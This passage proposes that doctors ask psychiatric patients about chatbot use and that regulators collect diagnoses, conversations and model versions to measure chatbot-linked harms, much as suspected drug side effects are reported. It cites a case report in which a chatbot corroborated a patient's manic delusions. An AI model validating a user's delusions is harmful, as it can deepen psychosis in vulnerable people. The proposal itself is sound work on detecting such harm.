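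Doctors could supply the missing diagnoses. Bergson and colleagues recommend routinely asking psychiatric patients about AI use, and the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests asking which models they use, how often, for what purposes, and how this affects their work and relationships. Doctors can already report a suspected drug side effect to a regulator without proving that the drug caused it. A similar scheme for chatbots could collect the diagnosis from the doctor, the conversation from a consenting patient, and the exact model versions from the company, since patients often can't know which version they were using.

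Such reports would still cover an unknown fraction of cases, and their number would rise with publicity. To calculate a rate from them, the regulator would need to know how many people had used each version and for how long, and only the company has that data.
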